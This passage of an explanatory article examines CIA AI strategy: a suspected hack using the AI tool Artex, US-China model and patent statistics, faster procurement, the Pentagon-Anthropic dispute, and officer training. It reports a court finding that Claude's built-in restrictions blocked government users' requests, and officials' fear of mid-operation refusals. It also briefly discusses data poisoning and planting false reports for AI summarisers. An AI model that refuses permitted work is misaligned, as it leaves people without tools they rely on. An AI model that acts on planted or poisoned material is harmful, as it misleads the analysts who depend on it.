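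Some of those people believed the hackers had used Artex, an AI hacking tool. A Chinese engineer had released it earlier in the year to help organisations defend their networks, and hackers then adapted it for attacks. Investigators did not know who was responsible. Two people said early signs, including the use of Artex, pointed towards China. But anyone could have obtained the tool once it was public, so its use is weak evidence of Chinese involvement.

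The reports don't name the system, but losing unclassified material can do damage whichever system it came from. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress told Starks that an adversary who can see what analysts search for learns about US intelligence priorities and blind spots. He added that such systems are hard to secure because they have to stay connected to the public internet.

An intruder who could alter the material as well as read it might do more harm by planting false reports for analysts and their AI tools to find. There is no public evidence that this happened. If it did, the analysts would have had to spot the false reports themselves, because a summarising tool would have treated those reports like any others.

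## What does she say about China, and how should the CIA keep pace?

Raman spoke more sharply about rival states in 2025 than in 2024. At the AWS Summit in June 2024, she spoke of adversaries' "plans, use and intentions" for AI, a routine subject for an intelligence agency. At Vanderbilt in April 2025, she named China as the United States' primary competitor in AI. She called AI "a strategic necessity" and said adversaries were using it to challenge American security "like never before".

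Some of the difference may come from the setting. The Vanderbilt summit was about modern conflict, and the university noted that many other speakers there shared her view of China. But she also gave evidence, so readers can check her claims.

### Had China closed the gap?

Raman cited the 2025 AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. "Chinese models have closed the quality gap," she said, adding that China led in AI publications and patents.

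Her first claim is close to the wording of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025*, which had come out that month. The report found that the gap between American and Chinese models on major tests had shrunk from double digits in 2023 to near parity in 2024. Its examples were MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The same passage began with the point that the United States still produced more of the top models, which is missing from the published summary of Raman's talk.

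| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models, 2024 | 40 | 15 |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 59 | 35 |
| Share of AI publications, 2023 | 9.2% | 23.2% |
| Share of citations to AI publications, 2023 | 13.0% | 22.6% |
| Papers among the 100 most cited, 2023 | 50 | 34 |

Raman was right about publications and patents. China accounted for 69.7% of AI patent grants as of 2023, according to Stanford HAI. Its researchers also wrote far more papers than Americans, although Americans wrote more of the most influential ones. The publication figures cover only papers in English, so they probably understate China's output. They also stop at 2023, more than a year before she spoke.

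The table's 2025 figures come from the next edition, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026). In one year, the ratio of American to Chinese notable models fell from about 2.7 to about 1.7. The number of Chinese papers among the 100 most cited reached 41 in 2024. Raman's word "closed" was fair for those test scores but premature for the number of leading models, though the trend has since gone the way she described.

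None of these figures measures how well a country uses AI for intelligence. A security service with detailed records on foreign officials, and officers who know how to search them, could get a lot out of a year-old model. Patents and papers don't show which models China's services run, what data they feed them or whether their officers trust the answers. The part of Raman's strategy that treats AI as an intelligence topic is meant to find that out. Ellis said in April 2026 that the agency had doubled its intelligence reporting on foreign technology, partly to track how China uses AI. Government Executive noted that such reports can cover semiconductors, cloud computing and research. Ellis was describing the number of reports and did not say how good they were.

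Epoch AI, a research group, found that since January 2026 the strongest open-weight models had trailed the strongest closed ones by an average of four months. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while a closed model stays under its maker's control. Many of China's best-known models are open-weight, but the average covers open-weight models from every country, so it is only a rough guide to China's position. The true gap may also be wider, because American companies do not release all of their strongest models.

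A lead of about four months is useful to the CIA only if its officers can start using a new American model within that time. For most of Raman's time in the job, that was nowhere near possible.

### Buying what it can and building the rest

Raman wants the CIA to buy commercial tools where possible and to build "exquisite" ones for classified problems. Any company might sell translation software, for example, but few would develop a tool to decide whether a hostile service has turned a CIA source. She said in June 2025 that the agency needed to partner with private industry and be ready to bring in new technology "as quickly as possible", according to GovCIO Media & Research.

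The case for buying is strong. Companies produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024 and over 90% in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. The CIA cannot realistically match them. "We're not a research organization," Raman said at Vanderbilt, explaining that the agency relies on universities and laboratories for some of its applied research. She had told Federal News Network in late 2023 that the CIA was extending its partnerships with universities and the national laboratories. The laboratories already employ scientists with security clearances, who can work on problems the agency could not show to most professors.

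In January 2026 Larry Taxson and Israel Soong warned companies not to assume that software that works on unclassified systems will also work on classified networks, which have no connection to the public internet. Taxson wanted suppliers to prove that their products run on those networks and are clearly better than what the CIA already has, according to ClearanceJobs.

Buying models also limits what the agency can check. Stanford HAI found that the makers of several of the largest models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, no longer disclose their training code or the size of their datasets. This makes Raman's concern about data poisoning harder to address, because the CIA can test a bought model's answers but may never learn what the model was trained on.

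### From three years to six months

In June 2026 Ratcliffe said that before he took over, acquiring a new tool for the whole agency took as long as 24 months on average, and the security assessment added at least nine more. The process "often took three years or more". At that rate, if the CIA had started buying ChatGPT when it came out in November 2022, officers would have received it in late 2025, several generations out of date.

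Ratcliffe said a new acquisition framework and a procurement executive were moving the CIA towards completing most purchases within six months. The agency had also passed authority down to the people closest to the work. He credited these changes with nearly 400 acquisitions in six months, which he said would previously have taken several years.

That is probably an improvement, but the number is hard to interpret. Ratcliffe did not say how many of the purchases involved AI, how large they were or how many of the products had reached officers. It is also unclear whether the six-month goal includes the security assessment. Even six months is longer than a four-month lead, though a contract that covers future versions of a model could keep the CIA from having to start again for each one.

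Ratcliffe admitted that the CIA "hasn't always been the easiest agency to work with" and blamed both its security requirements and its poorly coordinated approaches to companies. The new Office of Corporate Partnerships gives suppliers a single point of access. He had also invited Elon Musk and the leaders of Amazon, Google and Dell to the agency.

The Directorate of Mission Systems, which replaced the directorate that housed Raman's office, has a narrower job and concentrates on cybersecurity, data and infrastructure. The Center for Cyber Intelligence, which the CIA has elevated to a mission center, handles offensive cyber work. With fewer jobs, the new directorate may get through more of the dull work that AI depends on, such as connecting old databases.

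Amazon, which hosted the event, announced a $1 billion incentive programme to help intelligence agencies move their systems to the cloud. The CIA plans to use the programme, according to SC Media's *CIA reorganizes to embrace AI and quantum computing* (2026). The money would make the move cheaper, but it could also make it harder for the CIA to leave Amazon. Taxson said in January that the CIA wanted to combine several cloud providers, partly so it could switch to better AI tools without rebuilding everything.

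### The Anthropic dispute

A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, showed what can happen when the government depends on one supplier. Fortune (2026) reported that, until shortly before the dispute, Claude was the only AI model authorised for classified settings.

Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance inside the United States or for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He argued that the government can legally buy scattered records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He also thought that current models were too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a person. He supported using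 AI for lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, so his two exclusions would have had little effect on the uses Raman describes.

The Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use". Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the German broadcaster DW. If both men meant what they said, they disagreed more about who should set the limits on Claude's use than about what the Pentagon would do with it. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, also recalled fearing that a guardrail or a refusal would stop the software in the middle of a fight and put American forces at risk, Fortune reported.

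On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. President Trump told all federal agencies, including the CIA, to stop using Claude. Six weeks later, without naming Anthropic, Ellis said that "the whims of a single company" must not limit how the CIA uses AI and that the agency wanted to spread its work across several suppliers, according to Government Executive.

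"Whims" is an unfair word if Ellis meant Anthropic's two exclusions, because Amodei said the company's Pentagon contracts had never covered those uses. But his underlying point is sound, because a supplier may have good reasons for a restriction and still leave an officer without a tool she was counting on.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. At one hearing, the government argued that the company might withdraw its technology at any time over its "ideological" views. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that officials were meanwhile working out how to adopt Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful model, to counter cyber threats. It is hard to believe both that Anthropic is too dangerous to buy from and that the government needs its best product.

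The courts have so far disagreed with each other:

- On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally. She wrote that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance'" and had no articulable basis for thinking it would sabotage its model, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026), an Associated Press report. Her order left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, as Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, explained.
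- On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, by two votes to one. The majority found that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reported. Amodei had said in February that, to his knowledge, the two exclusions had not held back the military's use of Claude.

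On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

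For now, the designation bars the military and its contractors from using Claude. The CIA is not part of the military, and Lin ruled against the order to the other agencies, so the CIA can probably use Claude. Nobody has said publicly whether it does. Some of its contractors presumably also work for the Pentagon and may avoid Claude to be safe.

The CIA can therefore lose a model if its maker restricts it or the president bans the maker. Having several suppliers helps in both cases if the replacements have already passed security checks and officers have tested them on real work. The shared platform that Raman's office built should make switching easier because it hosts different models in a common way.

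An open-weight model running on the CIA's own computers would give the agency more independence, because the maker could not switch it off. But the agency would have to accept a somewhat weaker model, since the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. The agency is also unlikely to trust its secrets to a Chinese model, which would narrow the choice further.

### Training the officers it has

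Raman called the shortage of AI specialists a "huge challenge" in late 2023, although she praised the data scientists and analysts the CIA already had. Eighteen months later, she said the agency still wanted to hire AI engineers and machine learning specialists.

Private companies want the same people and pay them more. Soong acknowledged in January 2026 that the government may not match those salaries, but said it could offer a mission instead. The mission will persuade some people, but probably not enough to end the shortage. Raman's other answer is to train the existing workforce, from general staff to senior leaders, through the agency's AI Learning Center and its university partnerships. The CIA has since added an AI learning badge.

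Soong said that the greatest barriers to AI at the CIA were culture and talent rather than technology. He wanted more experts in the agency's missions who understand AI well enough to apply it correctly. An engineer can build a tool that searches Sudanese newspapers, but an analyst who has read them for years knows which ones copy from each other. He also wanted staff to separate the parts of their jobs that need human judgement from the parts that software can do, which is a lot to ask of people who fear for those jobs.

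Raman told the AWS Summit in June 2025 that the CIA wanted people who could work where technology and human intelligence meet, MeriTalk reported. Ratcliffe made a stronger demand for a similar mix of skills a year later, when he said that more officers would have to become as comfortable with code as they are with handling sources.

Faster buying makes training more urgent. Nearly 400 acquisitions in six months is about 15 a week. Many will be too small or specialised to affect most officers, but someone has to test each product and teach people to use it.

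The wider labour market is unlikely to help. Stanford HAI found in 2026 that the flow of AI researchers and developers into the United States had fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the latest year, although the country still has more of them than any other. The CIA hires only US citizens, so it could not have employed most of the newcomers straight away, but American companies could have. With fewer newcomers to hire, those companies will compete harder for the citizens the CIA wants.
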